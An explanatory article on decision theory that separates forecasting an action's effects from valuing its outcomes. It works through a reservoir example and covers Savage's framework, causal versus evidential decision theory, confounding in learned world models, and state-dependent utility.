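# Forecasting what an action will cause and judging how good the result is: the two steps of a preference-based decision

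## What are the two steps, and how do they produce a choice?

Decision theory studies how a person, an organisation or a machine should choose among options whose results are uncertain. In most of the theory, the decision-maker forecasts what each available action would cause, judges how good each of those results would be, and takes the action whose forecast results are best on average. The forecast depends on how the world works, while the judgement depends on the decision-maker's preferences over results. A choice that follows from those preferences, together with beliefs about how to bring the results about, is called preference-based.

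The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* separates the question of how to further one's goals in light of one's beliefs from the questions of what to believe and what to want. The two-step procedure addresses only the first question. It doesn't assess the beliefs and goals themselves, so a person can apply it faultlessly to a silly belief or a cruel goal. A good decision can also have a bad result. In the textbook's example, a doctor recommends a smallpox vaccine during an outbreak, knowing that it kills about one child in a million, and the patient dies of it. The recommendation was still right, given what the doctor knew.

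An action is one of the options open to the decision-maker. An outcome is a description of how the world turns out, and it must include everything the decision-maker cares about. If a prisoner cares what happens to his accomplice, "five years in prison" is an incomplete outcome because it leaves out the accomplice's sentence.

The forecast gives, for each action a and each outcome o, the probability P(o | do(a)) that o would come about if the decision-maker took a. The "do" is the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and it marks an action that someone brings about, as opposed to one that someone merely observes. The evaluation function U gives each outcome a number U(o) for how good it is; economists and philosophers usually call this number the outcome's utility. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, combines the two into a single quantity, the expected utility of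 an action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The decision-maker calculates this total for every action and chooses the action with the highest. "Expected" here means "averaged with probabilities as weights". For example, the expected result of rolling a six-sided die is 3.5, even though no roll can give 3.5.

### A reservoir before a storm

Suppose a reservoir operator hears that a storm may be coming. She can release water now to make room for the rain, or hold it. If she releases water and little rain falls, the town will run short. If she holds it and the rain is heavy, the valley may flood. The table below shows her forecast, with her evaluation of the outcomes in the bottom row.

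| | Fine | Shortage | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Hold | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Score of the outcome | 100 | 70 | 0 |

Releasing scores 0.68 × 100 + 0.30 × 70 + 0.02 × 0 = 89. Holding scores 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 0 = 90, so she holds.

Now suppose she decides that a flood should score −100 instead of 0. Releasing drops from 89 to 87 and holding drops from 90 to 80, so she releases, even though the probabilities in the table are unchanged. The two actions tie at 88.75 when a flood scores −12.5. She holds if the flood score is higher than that and releases if it is lower. A change in the forecast can also reverse the choice. With the original scores, cutting the chance of a shortage after a release from 30% to 20%, and adding the difference to "fine", raises releasing to 92, above the 90 for holding.

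The zero point of these scores is arbitrary. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* compares utilities to degrees Celsius: equal differences are meaningful, but an outcome with twice the number is not twice as good. Adding 100 to all three of the operator's scores would give 189 for releasing and 190 for holding, and she would still hold. The scores do determine which gambles she would accept. On the original scale, a shortage, at 70, is exactly as good to her as a gamble with a 70% chance of "fine" and a 30% chance of a flood. If the flood's score drops to −100, the gamble that matches a certain shortage has an 85% chance of "fine" and a 15% chance of a flood. The lower score means that she will accept less risk of a flood to avoid a shortage.

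Simpler rules give worse guidance because they ignore part of the table. Worst-case reasoning compares actions by their worst possible outcome. In the reservoir case that outcome is a flood either way, so the rule ranks the two actions equally, even though holding makes the flood five times as likely. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a clearer case against the rule. A farmer's hundred sheep have drunk from a contaminated well and will die without an antidote, which fails in about one sheep in a thousand. The worst case is a hundred dead sheep whether or not he treats them, so worst-case reasoning gives him no reason to buy the antidote.

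### Rating actions directly

Many reservoir operators would probably not do this arithmetic. They might repeat what they did last time, or follow a rule of thumb, such as releasing water if the reservoir is more than four-fifths full and the weather service has issued a warning. This is direct scoring, which means rating actions without forecasting their outcomes. A rule that uses dozens of readings to give each action a fine-grained score is still direct scoring if it does not use the probabilities or scores of outcomes.

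A good rule of thumb may have come from a forecast and an evaluation. An engineer may have done the calculation and written down only the answer, or operators may have dropped the rules that ended in floods. But a newcomer who reads the rule cannot tell whether its author thought floods were unlikely or tolerable, because either opinion favours holding the water. If the town then builds a hospital on the flood plain, an operator with the two-part table can lower the value assigned to a flood and recalculate, while an operator with only the rule of thumb has to find a new one.

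Worst-case reasoning requires listing outcomes and ranking them, and leaves out only their probabilities, so it is not direct scoring in this sense.

### Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage

The idea of averaging over possible results goes back to eighteenth-century debates about the value of gambles. The modern theory also explains where the probabilities and utilities come from. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, credits the philosopher Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926, with the earliest derivation of expected utility from axioms about preference. Ramsey distrusted introspection as a way to measure how strongly people believe things, and accepted as evidence only what a person chooses or would choose. A single choice reflects both what a person believes and what they want, so he had to infer both from the same evidence. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes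 this problem as the simultaneous determination of belief and desire.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, avoided that difficulty in the 1940s by taking the probabilities as known. Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility* that economists had just rebuilt their subject on preferences alone and thought they had eliminated numerical utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern brought it back almost immediately by assigning a number to each outcome and valuing an uncertain prospect at the probability-weighted average of those numbers.

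The statistician Leonard Savage first published a framework that does not require known probabilities in 1954. In it, a state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, illustrates these terms with an omelet. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and the cook must decide whether to break a sixth, of unknown quality, into the bowl, break it into a saucer for inspection, or throw it away. The states are "good" and "rotten". Breaking the egg into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet in one state and five ruined eggs in the other, while using the saucer guarantees an omelet but leaves a saucer to wash. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage doubles the number of states to cover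 both answers.

Savage's consequences are what this terminology calls outcomes, and the reservoir fits his scheme without strain:

| State | Probability | Release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The storm misses | 30% | shortage | fine |
| Ordinary storm | 60% | fine | fine |
| Heavy storm | 8% | fine | flood |
| Extreme storm | 2% | flood | flood |

Adding up the probabilities of the states in which each outcome occurs reproduces the operator's forecast: 68% fine, 30% shortage and 2% flood if she releases, and 90% fine and 10% flood if she holds.

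This framework does not always fit so easily. Bradley lists three conditions: the state and the act must together determine the consequence, the act must not affect which state obtains, and a consequence must be worth the same in every state. The weather meets the second condition, since operating the sluice gates does not change it. Health insurance may not, if people who buy it take less care of themselves. Where the states are hard to specify, Bradley suggests assigning probabilities directly to consequences, given the act, as P(o | do(a)) does. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can then judge the chance of staying dry without first listing every possible hole in the umbrella, gust of wind and angle of rain.

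Savage derived both a probability and a utility from preferences among acts. He assumed that a person can rank all acts consistently, so that someone who prefers neither f to g nor g to h does not prefer f to h. He also assumed that states in which two acts have the same consequence make no difference to the choice between them. This second assumption is based on his sure-thing principle, which he illustrates with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican candidate were to win the election, would also buy it if the Democrat were to win, and so concludes that he should buy it now. With a few more axioms, Savage proved that the person's preferences match the ranking of acts by expected utility for one probability over states and one utility over consequences. This uniqueness depends on each consequence having the same utility in every state. Halpern and Piermont (2024) proved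 a similar theorem for preferences over interventions, deriving a causal model as well as a probability and a utility.

Savage proved that a consistent chooser behaves as if a probability and a utility had produced the choices, but he did not prove that the chooser actually has either. He wanted to base preference on decisions between acts rather than on answers to introspective questions, and he used the axioms mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". Bradley points out that a sceptic can accept every axiom and still deny that the resulting probabilities measure anyone's real beliefs. He adds that anything that chooses in a patterned way has preferences in the thin sense of a pattern in its choices, and researchers have applied decision theory on that basis to animals, plants, machines and groups.

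An operator who follows a rule of thumb could therefore pass Savage's test. If her choices are consistent over a wide enough range of cases, some pair of tables reproduces them, even though she uses only the rule. A machine that stores a forecast and an evaluation function separately, and multiplies one by the other, may choose exactly as she does, so its choices alone would not reveal that its designers built it with two parts.

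### Sequences of actions

Most real decisions are part of a series. If the operator releases water today, she must decide again tomorrow with less of it. Savage dealt with such series by treating the choice of a whole plan as one decision. The cook's list of acts should have entries such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" instead of just "break into bowl". Taken literally, this would require a person to decide at the outset how to act in every contingency of a lifetime. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and thought it beyond human power even for a picnic or a game of chess. He proposed isolating problems small enough to treat this way, but admitted that he could give no general criteria for doing so.

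The usual tool for planning step by step is the Markov decision process. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* introduces it as the mathematical basis of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. "State" now means the situation at a given moment, which for the reservoir is the water level and the weather outlook. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement learning* describes the process as a loop. The decision-maker observes the state and acts as the policy directs, a transition function generates the next state, a reward function yields a number, and the loop repeats.

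The two steps are still there. The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), is a forecast of the next state s′ from the present state s and the action a. The reward function evaluates single moments. To add up rewards that arrive at different times, the designer picks a discount factor γ, a number below 1, and multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives ten steps late counts for about 35; with γ at 0.99 it counts for about 90. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow it:

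V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The operator need not trace every possible future each time she acts, provided she has these values. She scores an action by looking one step ahead and adding, for each state that might come next, its immediate reward and its discounted value:

Score of a in s = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′) + γV(s′)], summed over all next states s′.

In this example, the original scores of 100, 70 and 0 are the immediate rewards, and the situation that follows has a value of 500 after a fine outcome, 480 after a shortage and 0 after a flood, because a flood wrecks the gates for years. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, releasing gets 89 + 0.9 × 484 = 524.6 and holding gets 90 + 0.9 × 450 = 495. The operator therefore releases, even though holding has the higher expected immediate reward and her score for the flood itself has not changed. Any discount factor above about 0.03 would lead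 to the same choice.

The 70 is a judgement about shortages only, whereas the 480 combines a forecast of what is likely to happen after a shortage, under a particular policy, with a judgement of how good all of that would be. If the climate turns drier, the 480 will be wrong even though nobody's preferences have changed.

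## Why must the forecast be about what the action causes?

The expected-utility formula uses P(o | do(a)), the chance of outcome o if the decision-maker brings about action a. Records of past decisions instead give P(o | a), how often o occurred when people took action a. The two can differ greatly when whatever led people to act also affected the outcome.

### The flood records

Suppose half of the storms that reach the reservoir are severe and half are mild. Past operators had an upstream gauge that told them which kind was coming, and they released water before 90% of severe storms and 10% of mild ones. The gauge has since broken, so today's operator must pick one action for all storms. She has the records of 1,000 of them:

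| | Releases | Floods after a release | Holds | Floods after a hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe storms | 450 | 45 (10%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Mild storms | 50 | 0 (0%) | 450 | 9 (2%) |
| All storms | 500 | 45 (9%) | 500 | 24 (4.8%) |

Releasing was safer than holding in both severe and mild storms, but across all storms, floods followed releases almost twice as often as holds. This happened because operators released mostly when a severe storm was coming. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Storm severity is a confounder because it influenced both the action and the outcome.

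To forecast the effect of her own choice, the operator should take the flood rate in each kind of storm and weight it by how common that kind is:

P(flood | do(release)) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0% = 5%

P(flood | do(hold)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%

The bottom row of the table averages the same flood rates but wrongly gives severe storms a weight of 90% for releases and 10% for holds.

If we ignore shortages and score "fine" at 100 and a flood at 0, an operator who uses the bottom row scores releasing at 91 and holding at 95.2, so she holds. The correct scores are 95 for releasing and 84 for holding. She has judged the outcomes correctly but chosen an action that causes 11 more floods in every hundred storms. If she cared more about floods and scored one at −100, the apparent advantage of holding would double from 4.2 points to 8.4, making her more confident in the mistake.

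The 9% would have been the right estimate for a valley resident who saw the gates open under the old operators, because open gates were a sign of a severe storm. Traders in a conditional prediction market, who bet on an outcome given that someone takes a certain decision, are in the same position as the resident. The new operator shouldn't use this figure, because she learns nothing about the storm from opening the gates herself.

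### Evidential and causal decision theory

Savage ruled out such mistakes by requiring that the states not depend on the act. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, illustrates the requirement with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She lists two states, "will pass" and "won't pass", notices that not studying is more fun in both, and concludes that she shouldn't study. Her reasoning fails because studying changes her chance of passing.

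The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the requirement in the 1960s and let the probability of each state vary with the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a and s), summed over all states s.

Suppose the student has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. With study, she scores passing at 1 and failing at −8; without it, 5 and −2. Studying has an expected score of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6, so she studies. Philosophers call this approach evidential decision theory, because P(s | a) measures how strongly the act would be evidence for the state. One attraction is that it needs no concept of causation, which Bertrand Russell thought so confused that he wanted the word "cause" removed from philosophy. One drawback is that, unlike in Savage's theory, a person's choices don't determine a unique set of probabilities.

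An evidential decision theorist would release the water in the reservoir case. The probabilities in Jeffrey's formula are the decision-maker's own, and the operator knows that, with the gauge broken, her choice is not evidence of how severe the storm will be. Her probability of a severe storm is 50% whether she releases or holds, so Jeffrey's formula also gives 5% and 16%. The formula differs from a causal forecast only when the decision-maker's choice is evidence about something it cannot affect.

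Causal decision theorists wanted a formula that ignores such evidence. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper replaced P(o | a) with the probability that o would result if the person were to do a. In 1981, David Lewis averaged over hypotheses about how outcomes depend on the available acts, giving each a probability that does not vary with the act. The reservoir example has two such hypotheses, one for each kind of storm, and Lewis's average gives the 5% and 16% calculated earlier. In 1999, James Joyce showed that the evidential and causal formulas differ only in whether the person supposes the act as something she learns she has done or as something she makes happen. He derived both formulas from preferences, much as Savage derived his own theory.

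### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which the two theories disagree. A transparent box holds £1,000, and a blue box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take the blue box alone or both boxes. The night before she chooses, a demon scans her brain to predict her choice, and puts the million in the blue box only if it expects her to take that box alone. Its past predictions have almost always been right.

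If she is 95% confident in the prediction, taking the blue box alone has an evidential expected value of 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000. Taking both has an evidential expected value of 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000. Taking the blue box alone has the higher value at any accuracy above 50.05%. A causal decision theorist replies that the contents were fixed last night, so taking both boxes is worth exactly £1,000 more, whatever probability the person gives to the million being there.

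The only aim is money, and the best argument for taking one box is the record of past players. Nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. A person who accepts those facts can expect the same result as most people who made the choice she makes.

The best argument for taking both boxes, as *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents it, involves a friend who has seen inside the blue box. The friend will advise taking both whether that box is empty or holds the million, so the chooser already knows what a fully informed adviser would tell her. Players who took one box ended up richer than those who took both, but their choice did not make them rich. People who fly business class are likewise richer than people who fly economy, but not because they bought the ticket. The one-box players did well because they found a million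 in the box, and each would have had £1,000 more by taking both. Evidential decision theory even implies that the chooser should pay £100,000 to stop the demon from revealing the contents, because once she knew them she would take both boxes, and the prospect of taking both is bad news about what is inside.

Tobacco companies once promoted a theory that, if true, would provide a more realistic case. It held that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and that smoking itself is harmless. Suppose that smoking adds 1 to a person's utility and cancer subtracts 10, and that she puts the chance of cancer at 80% if she smokes and 20% if she doesn't. Evidential expected utility is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, which favors abstaining even though, on this theory, it wouldn't lower her risk of cancer. Defenders of Jeffrey's approach usually answer that the gene affects smoking only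 through the desire to smoke, so a person who already knows how much she wants to smoke learns nothing more about her genes by smoking.

That answer works for many everyday cases, but it does not settle Newcomb's problem, which philosophers still disagree about after more than fifty years. The formula with do(a) follows causal decision theory. The dispute does not matter for the reservoir operator, because both theories reject the bottom row of the table.

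### When do records reveal what an action would do?

Engineers now face the operator's problem when they train a world model, a learned forecaster that predicts the next state of an environment from the present state and an action. The training data usually consist of recordings of people or machines at work. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, sets out when such a model forecasts the effects of interventions. If H is the information available before the choice, A the action and Y the outcome, then P(Y | H, A) equals P(Y | H, do(A)) under these conditions:

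- Consistency: the outcome recorded after an action is the one that choosing the action would have produced.
- Exchangeability: among cases with the same H, the choice of action is unrelated to what each action would have led to.
- Positivity: for each H, the recorded decision-makers sometimes took every action under consideration.

The flood records meet all of these if H includes the gauge reading. If nobody wrote the reading down, exchangeability fails, and a larger archive would not help. Yu proves this with a demonstrator who sees a hidden coin and takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In one world the action determines the outcome, and in another the coin does. Both worlds produce the same recordings, because the action and outcome always match. A newcomer who always takes action 1 gets outcome 1 every time in the first world, but only half the time in the second.

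Positivity fails if, for example, demonstrators always take an action worth ½ and never try an alternative that is worth 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. Regret is the true value of the best action minus the true value of the action chosen. A learner that copies the demonstrators risks a regret of ½. The best it can do from the recordings alone is to choose between the two actions with equal probability, for an expected regret of ¼ in either world. Trying the alternative once would reveal its value, and the learner could then choose with zero regret.

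Yu applies this analysis to robot controllers that first predict a future and then infer the action that usually goes with it. With perfect training, such a controller copies its demonstrators' habits. Selecting only the good futures would not help in the reservoir case. Operators held the water in 476 of the 931 recorded storms without a flood, so holding is the action that more often goes with a dry valley. To choose well, a controller has to fix each candidate action in turn and compare the forecasts. Yu's proofs assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they show what cannot be learned from recordings even under those conditions, but not how well any particular network will do.

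### World models that barely respond to the action

A network can receive the action as an input and still learn to neglect it. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, explain how. If demonstrators nearly always do the same thing in a given situation, the situation alone is enough to predict what happens next. The model can then fit its recordings with the average future under the demonstrators' policy π,

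P(s′ | s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s), summed over all actions a,

which no longer depends on the action that a planner asks about. In a simulated task called Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, so whenever it is far from the block it moves towards it. A model trained on those recordings failed when the robot had to avoid the block instead, even though each position and each movement was familiar on its own. Models that received exact positions instead of images also did worse on the new goals, so poor vision cannot be the whole explanation. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) describes the same bias in video models trained on near-expert recordings, which tend to predict success whatever the robot is told to do.

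Standard accuracy tests can miss this fault. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a model that predicts no change at all has a low average error. Such a model also gives every plan the same score, as Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AD-WM*. They trained a model to predict the change from one moment to the next in a way that let a second network work out which action had caused it. On difficult starting positions in a simulated cube-moving task, success rose from 3.7% to 52.0%. Predicting changes alone raised it to 34.7%, so requiring the action to be recoverable accounts for only part of the gain.

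*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan et al., 2026) calculates how large the hidden error can be in a simplified setting with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. If only 1% of the variance in the recorded actions is independent of the state, a model's squared error can be 100 times as large for freely varied actions as for recorded ones. That figure is for a model constructed to be wrong in the direction where the recordings vary least, and a typical model may do better. If none of the variance is independent of the state, the effect of the action cannot be recovered at all.

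*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by keeping a recorded starting point and result fixed and varying the action. The researchers often found a nearby action for which the model's prediction fitted the recorded result better than its prediction for the true action did. When they ran these substitutes in the simulator, the outcomes missed the recorded result. Almost any imperfect model will make this error for some tiny change to the true action, but many of the errors persisted when the researchers made the changes five times as large. Penalising these errors in training raised one model's success rate from 82.0% to 95.8% on a strict navigation test, and from 81.4% to 84.4% on Push-T.

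Errors in how a forecast responds to actions are not always the ones to fix. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated error shared by all actions from error in the differences between them. For example, a forecaster that overstates the chance of a flood by three percentage points for every action has shared error but still ranks the actions correctly. Shared error was the larger of the two in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the ranking of actions more than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. The other combinations were inconclusive on at least one measure, and in a separate study of another model, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. Retraining models to respond more accurately to actions brought no confirmed improvement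 in task success.

One remedy is to reweight the recordings. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) describes a training method that gives a recorded case more weight the less often demonstrators took that action in that situation. In the reservoir example, operators held the water in 50 severe storms and released it in 450, and after reweighting the two groups each count as 250 storms. With the mild storms adjusted in the same way, the estimated flood rates are 5% for releasing and 16% for holding. The method requires a record of each storm's severity and at least a few cases of each action. Running the model more times on each candidate action reduces random scatter but doesn't remove the bias. If nobody has ever held the water in a severe storm, there is no case to reweight, and someone has to try it or find other evidence of what would happen.

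## Can forecasts and values be told apart by watching choices?

Ramsey had to infer belief and desire from the same choices. An observer may not need to separate the two to predict a person's next choice, but does need to in order to change her behaviour or rely on her opinion. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* gives the example of a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. People may go unbuckled because they find the belts uncomfortable or because they think that only reckless drivers have accidents, and their behaviour looks the same either way. Better belts would help in the first case, but in the second the government should publicise the risks.

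Savage's theorem separates belief from desire only if each consequence is worth the same in every state, and we cannot confirm this by observing choices.

### Splitting a product

Suppose that utility may depend on the state as well as on the consequence. An act a that leads to consequence a(s) in state s then has the score

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × U(s, a(s)), summed over all states s.

For any other probabilities q, we can define a new utility V(s, x) = p(s) × U(s, x) / q(s), as long as neither p nor q assigns zero to any state. Then q(s) × V(s, x) equals p(s) × U(s, x) in every state, so every act has the same score as before and every choice stays the same.

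The reservoir operator put 60% on an ordinary storm and 8% on a heavy one. Suppose a colleague puts 64% on an ordinary storm and 4% on a heavy one. She values every outcome of a heavy storm at twice the operator's figure, and every outcome of an ordinary storm at 93.75% of the operator's figure. She scores releasing at 0.30 × 70 + 0.64 × 93.75 + 0.04 × 200 + 0.02 × 0 = 89, and holding at 0.30 × 100 + 0.64 × 93.75 = 90, the same scores the operator gave. They would also give the same score to every other plan for the reservoir, although the operator thinks a heavy storm is twice as likely as her colleague does.

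Savage's theorem picks out the operator's pair because it is the only one in which an outcome has the same utility whatever the weather. Baccelli (2019) points out in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the colleague's pair satisfies all the same axioms, because it represents the same preferences. The choice between the two pairs is therefore the theorist's.

Ramsey's method has the same gap. He started with a proposition whose truth the person does not care about, and gave it a probability of ½ if she was equally happy to win a prize if it was true or if it was false. Her indifference would fit a probability of ⅓ equally well if prizes were worth twice as much to her when the proposition was true. Ramsey assumed that a prize is worth the same to her either way, but her bets do not show this.

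### Dollars and yen

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example in which both readings look natural, unlike the colleague's tastes, which may seem contrived. A person is indifferent among three bets, each of which pays $1 in a different one of three possible states. If a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, she must think the states equally likely.

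The states, however, are exchange rates. She must also be indifferent among ¥100 in the first state, ¥125 in the second and ¥150 in the third, because each amount is what a dollar buys in that state. An observer who works in yen will see that she wants a bigger prize to bet on the third state and conclude that she thinks it less likely. If a yen is worth the same to her in every state, and twice as many yen are worth twice as much, her probabilities are proportional to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150.

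| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yen per dollar | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| Her probabilities, read from dollar bets | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| Her probabilities, read from yen bets | 0.4054 | 0.3243 | 0.2703 |

She has only one set of preferences, and it satisfies Savage's axioms whether the prizes are counted in dollars or in yen. Because the exchange rate varies from state to state, the dollar and the yen cannot both be worth the same to her in every state, and an observer cannot tell from her bets which of them is, if either. He might look instead at what the money buys, but then he would have to assume that the goods are worth the same to her in every state.

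### The man whose wife faces an operation

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem with Savage in a 1971 letter. He described a man whose wife must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. The man can bet on the result, but he may value money differently if she dies. Savage answered that the wife's fate should be part of the outcome, so that "$50 and she is alive" differs from "$50 and she has died". Baccelli (2015) objects in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that Savage's theory would then require the man to rank impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and she is alive" even if the operation kills her. Savage admitted that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until something better turned up (quoted in Tsakas, 2025, *Belief identification by proxy*).

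In Baccelli's version, the husband, Mr Smith, is a surgeon whose opinion of the operation is worth having. Baccelli considers four ways he might react to his wife's death. In each, winning $x is worth x to him if she lives. Savage's third postulate, P3, requires that someone who prefers one consequence to another outright also prefer it given any event that makes a difference to him. The fourth, P4, requires that the size of the prize not affect which event he would rather bet on.

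| If she dies, Mr Smith is | $x is then worth | Postulate broken | What his bets suggest about her death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | P4 only | Its likelihood changes with the prize |
| Ascetic | −x | P3 only | It is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | None | It has no chance of happening |
| Downhearted | x/2 | None | It has a probability of ⅓, though he thinks ½ |

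The cautious husband thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving the operation. He values money at face value if she lives but only at its square root if she dies. He can bet on either of two events to win $100: her death, or an event that has a 10% chance and can occur only if she lives. The bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he picks the other and seems to think the 10% event is likelier. With a $9 prize, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he bets on her death and seems to think the opposite. The ascetic husband, who wants no money if he is widowed, prefers no prize to a bet that pays $1 if his wife dies, as if he thought her death had a probability below zero.

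None of these men is irrational. P4 requires a man's attitude to risk to be the same whatever happens to his wife, which makes his beliefs easier to measure, but rationality hardly requires this. The devastated and downhearted husbands pose a bigger problem for an observer, because their bets pass all of Savage's tests and still misrepresent their beliefs. If the devastated husband's wife relied on his bets, she would go into the operation wrongly believing that he, a surgeon, thought it was perfectly safe.

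Mr Smith's wish that she live does not by itself distort the probabilities inferred from his bets. As Tsakas notes, adding a fixed amount to the utility of every prize in one state changes no choice between bets, because he gets that amount whichever bet he takes. The distortion arises when extra money is worth more to him in one state than in the other. An earlier draft, Tsakas (2023), gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, her indifference implies that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. If money is worth twice as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, it implies about 82%.

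Ordinary financial interests can have this effect too. Small investors copy the forecasts of institutions whose portfolios they can't see. An institution that would lose heavily in a crash has a reason to bet on one as a hedge, even if it thinks a crash is unlikely. Psychologists who study wishful thinking have a similar problem, because a voter who bets heavily on her own party may be too optimistic about its chances, or may enjoy money more when her party wins.

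### What the repairs assume

One response is to stop trying to separate forecasts from values. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, drop Savage's axiom P4 and represent a person's preferences by a number for each consequence in each state, without dividing that number into a probability and a utility. These numbers predict many of the person's choices, but Mrs Smith can't learn her chances from them.

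The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking Mr Smith for two rankings. He first ranks ordinary bets, which reveal only the product of probability and utility. He then ranks imaginary lotteries over pairs such as "she has died and you have $50", with the chance of each pair stated. Because he is given the chances, the second ranking depends on his utilities and not on his own forecast. Dividing the products by these utilities gives his probabilities. The downhearted husband's bets give a dollar twice as much weight if his wife lives. His imaginary choices show that a dollar is worth twice as much to him in that case, so he must think the two results equally likely. The division fails for the devastated husband because no prize matters to him if she dies, but his imaginary choices still show that his indifference comes from grief rather than from certainty that she will live.

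This method assumes that the imaginary preferences agree with the real ones where they overlap. It also uses evidence that no observed choice could supply. One lottery may give Mrs Smith a 30% chance of survival and another 80%, but her husband never has to choose between two beliefs about the operation. Baccelli accepts this and concludes that any complete solution must count some preferences that are not choices.

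Another proposal, which goes back to work by the economist Jacques Drèze in 1961, uses people who can influence the event they are betting on. Suppose a manager can move the chance of an employee's promotion anywhere between ¼ and ¾ by what she says about him. Whatever bet she holds, she will push the chance of the result that suits her better up to ¾. An observer now tries to explain her bets with a rival utility, multiplied by k if the promotion happens and by m if it doesn't. To keep every score the same, he must divide her probabilities by the same numbers. They still have to add up to 1, whichever way she pushes:

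¾/k + ¼/m = 1 and ¼/k + ¾/m = 1.

The only solution is k = m = 1, so there is no rival. If the manager had no influence and the forecast were fixed at ½, the only requirement would be ½/k + ½/m = 1, which has infinitely many solutions, such as k = 2 and m = ⅔.

*Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) proves a general version of this result under restrictive assumptions. Pushing must cost the manager nothing, or the same in every direction, and what a prize is worth to her in a given state must not depend on which bet she holds. She also needs enough different ways to push. Baccelli gives an example with three states and three attainable sets of probabilities, in which a rival account still fits the person's choices because the sets differ in only one direction. In all three sets, the observer can double the probability of the first state and reduce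 that of the third state by a third, then adjust the utilities to match. The paper concludes that influence does not, in general, identify beliefs. It would not help with Mr Smith, since he cannot influence whether his wife survives.

The same equations apply to some people who have no influence but do not maximise expected utility. Mononen considers someone so averse to uncertainty that she judges each health insurance contract by whichever probability of injury makes it look worst. She buys cover until she would be equally well off injured or healthy, so her purchase reveals an outcome with injury and an outcome without it that she values equally. Mononen proves that for a wide class of such people, choices can determine both utilities and probabilities, and describes expected utility as a knife-edge case in which they can't. However, Baccelli warns that the probabilities inferred for these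 people may reflect their dislike of uncertainty as well as their beliefs.

Tsakas returns to ordinary bets but changes what they are about. Suppose the paralysed man is in a drug trial, and his wife knows he has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. She cares whether he recovers but, for a given outcome, does not care which he got. If he recovers, a dollar is therefore worth the same to her whether he got the drug or the placebo. So if she bets on which he got, and the bets count only if he recovers, they show her true probabilities for drug and placebo given that he recovers. Bets that count only if he stays paralysed likewise show her probabilities given that he does.

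Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that he had the drug if he recovers, and a 20% chance if he does not. Her probability r of his recovery must then satisfy 0.6r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 75%. Bayes' rule gives a 60% chance of recovery on the placebo, which is what she would have forecast if there had been no trial.

Tsakas calls the treatment a proxy. It works like an instrumental variable in econometrics, replacing an assumption that is hard to believe with one that is easier to defend. She can value money differently depending on whether her husband recovers, but she must not care about the treatment for its own sake, as she might if the drug had side effects. She must also believe that the drug makes a difference. If she thinks it barely works, small errors in her answers cause large errors in the result. For example, answers of 51% and 47% would also give r = 75%, but if the second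 were 49%, r would fall to 50%.

This looks like the most practical repair for someone who can find a suitable proxy, because it needs neither imaginary choices nor influence over the result. It still depends on judging what the person cares about.

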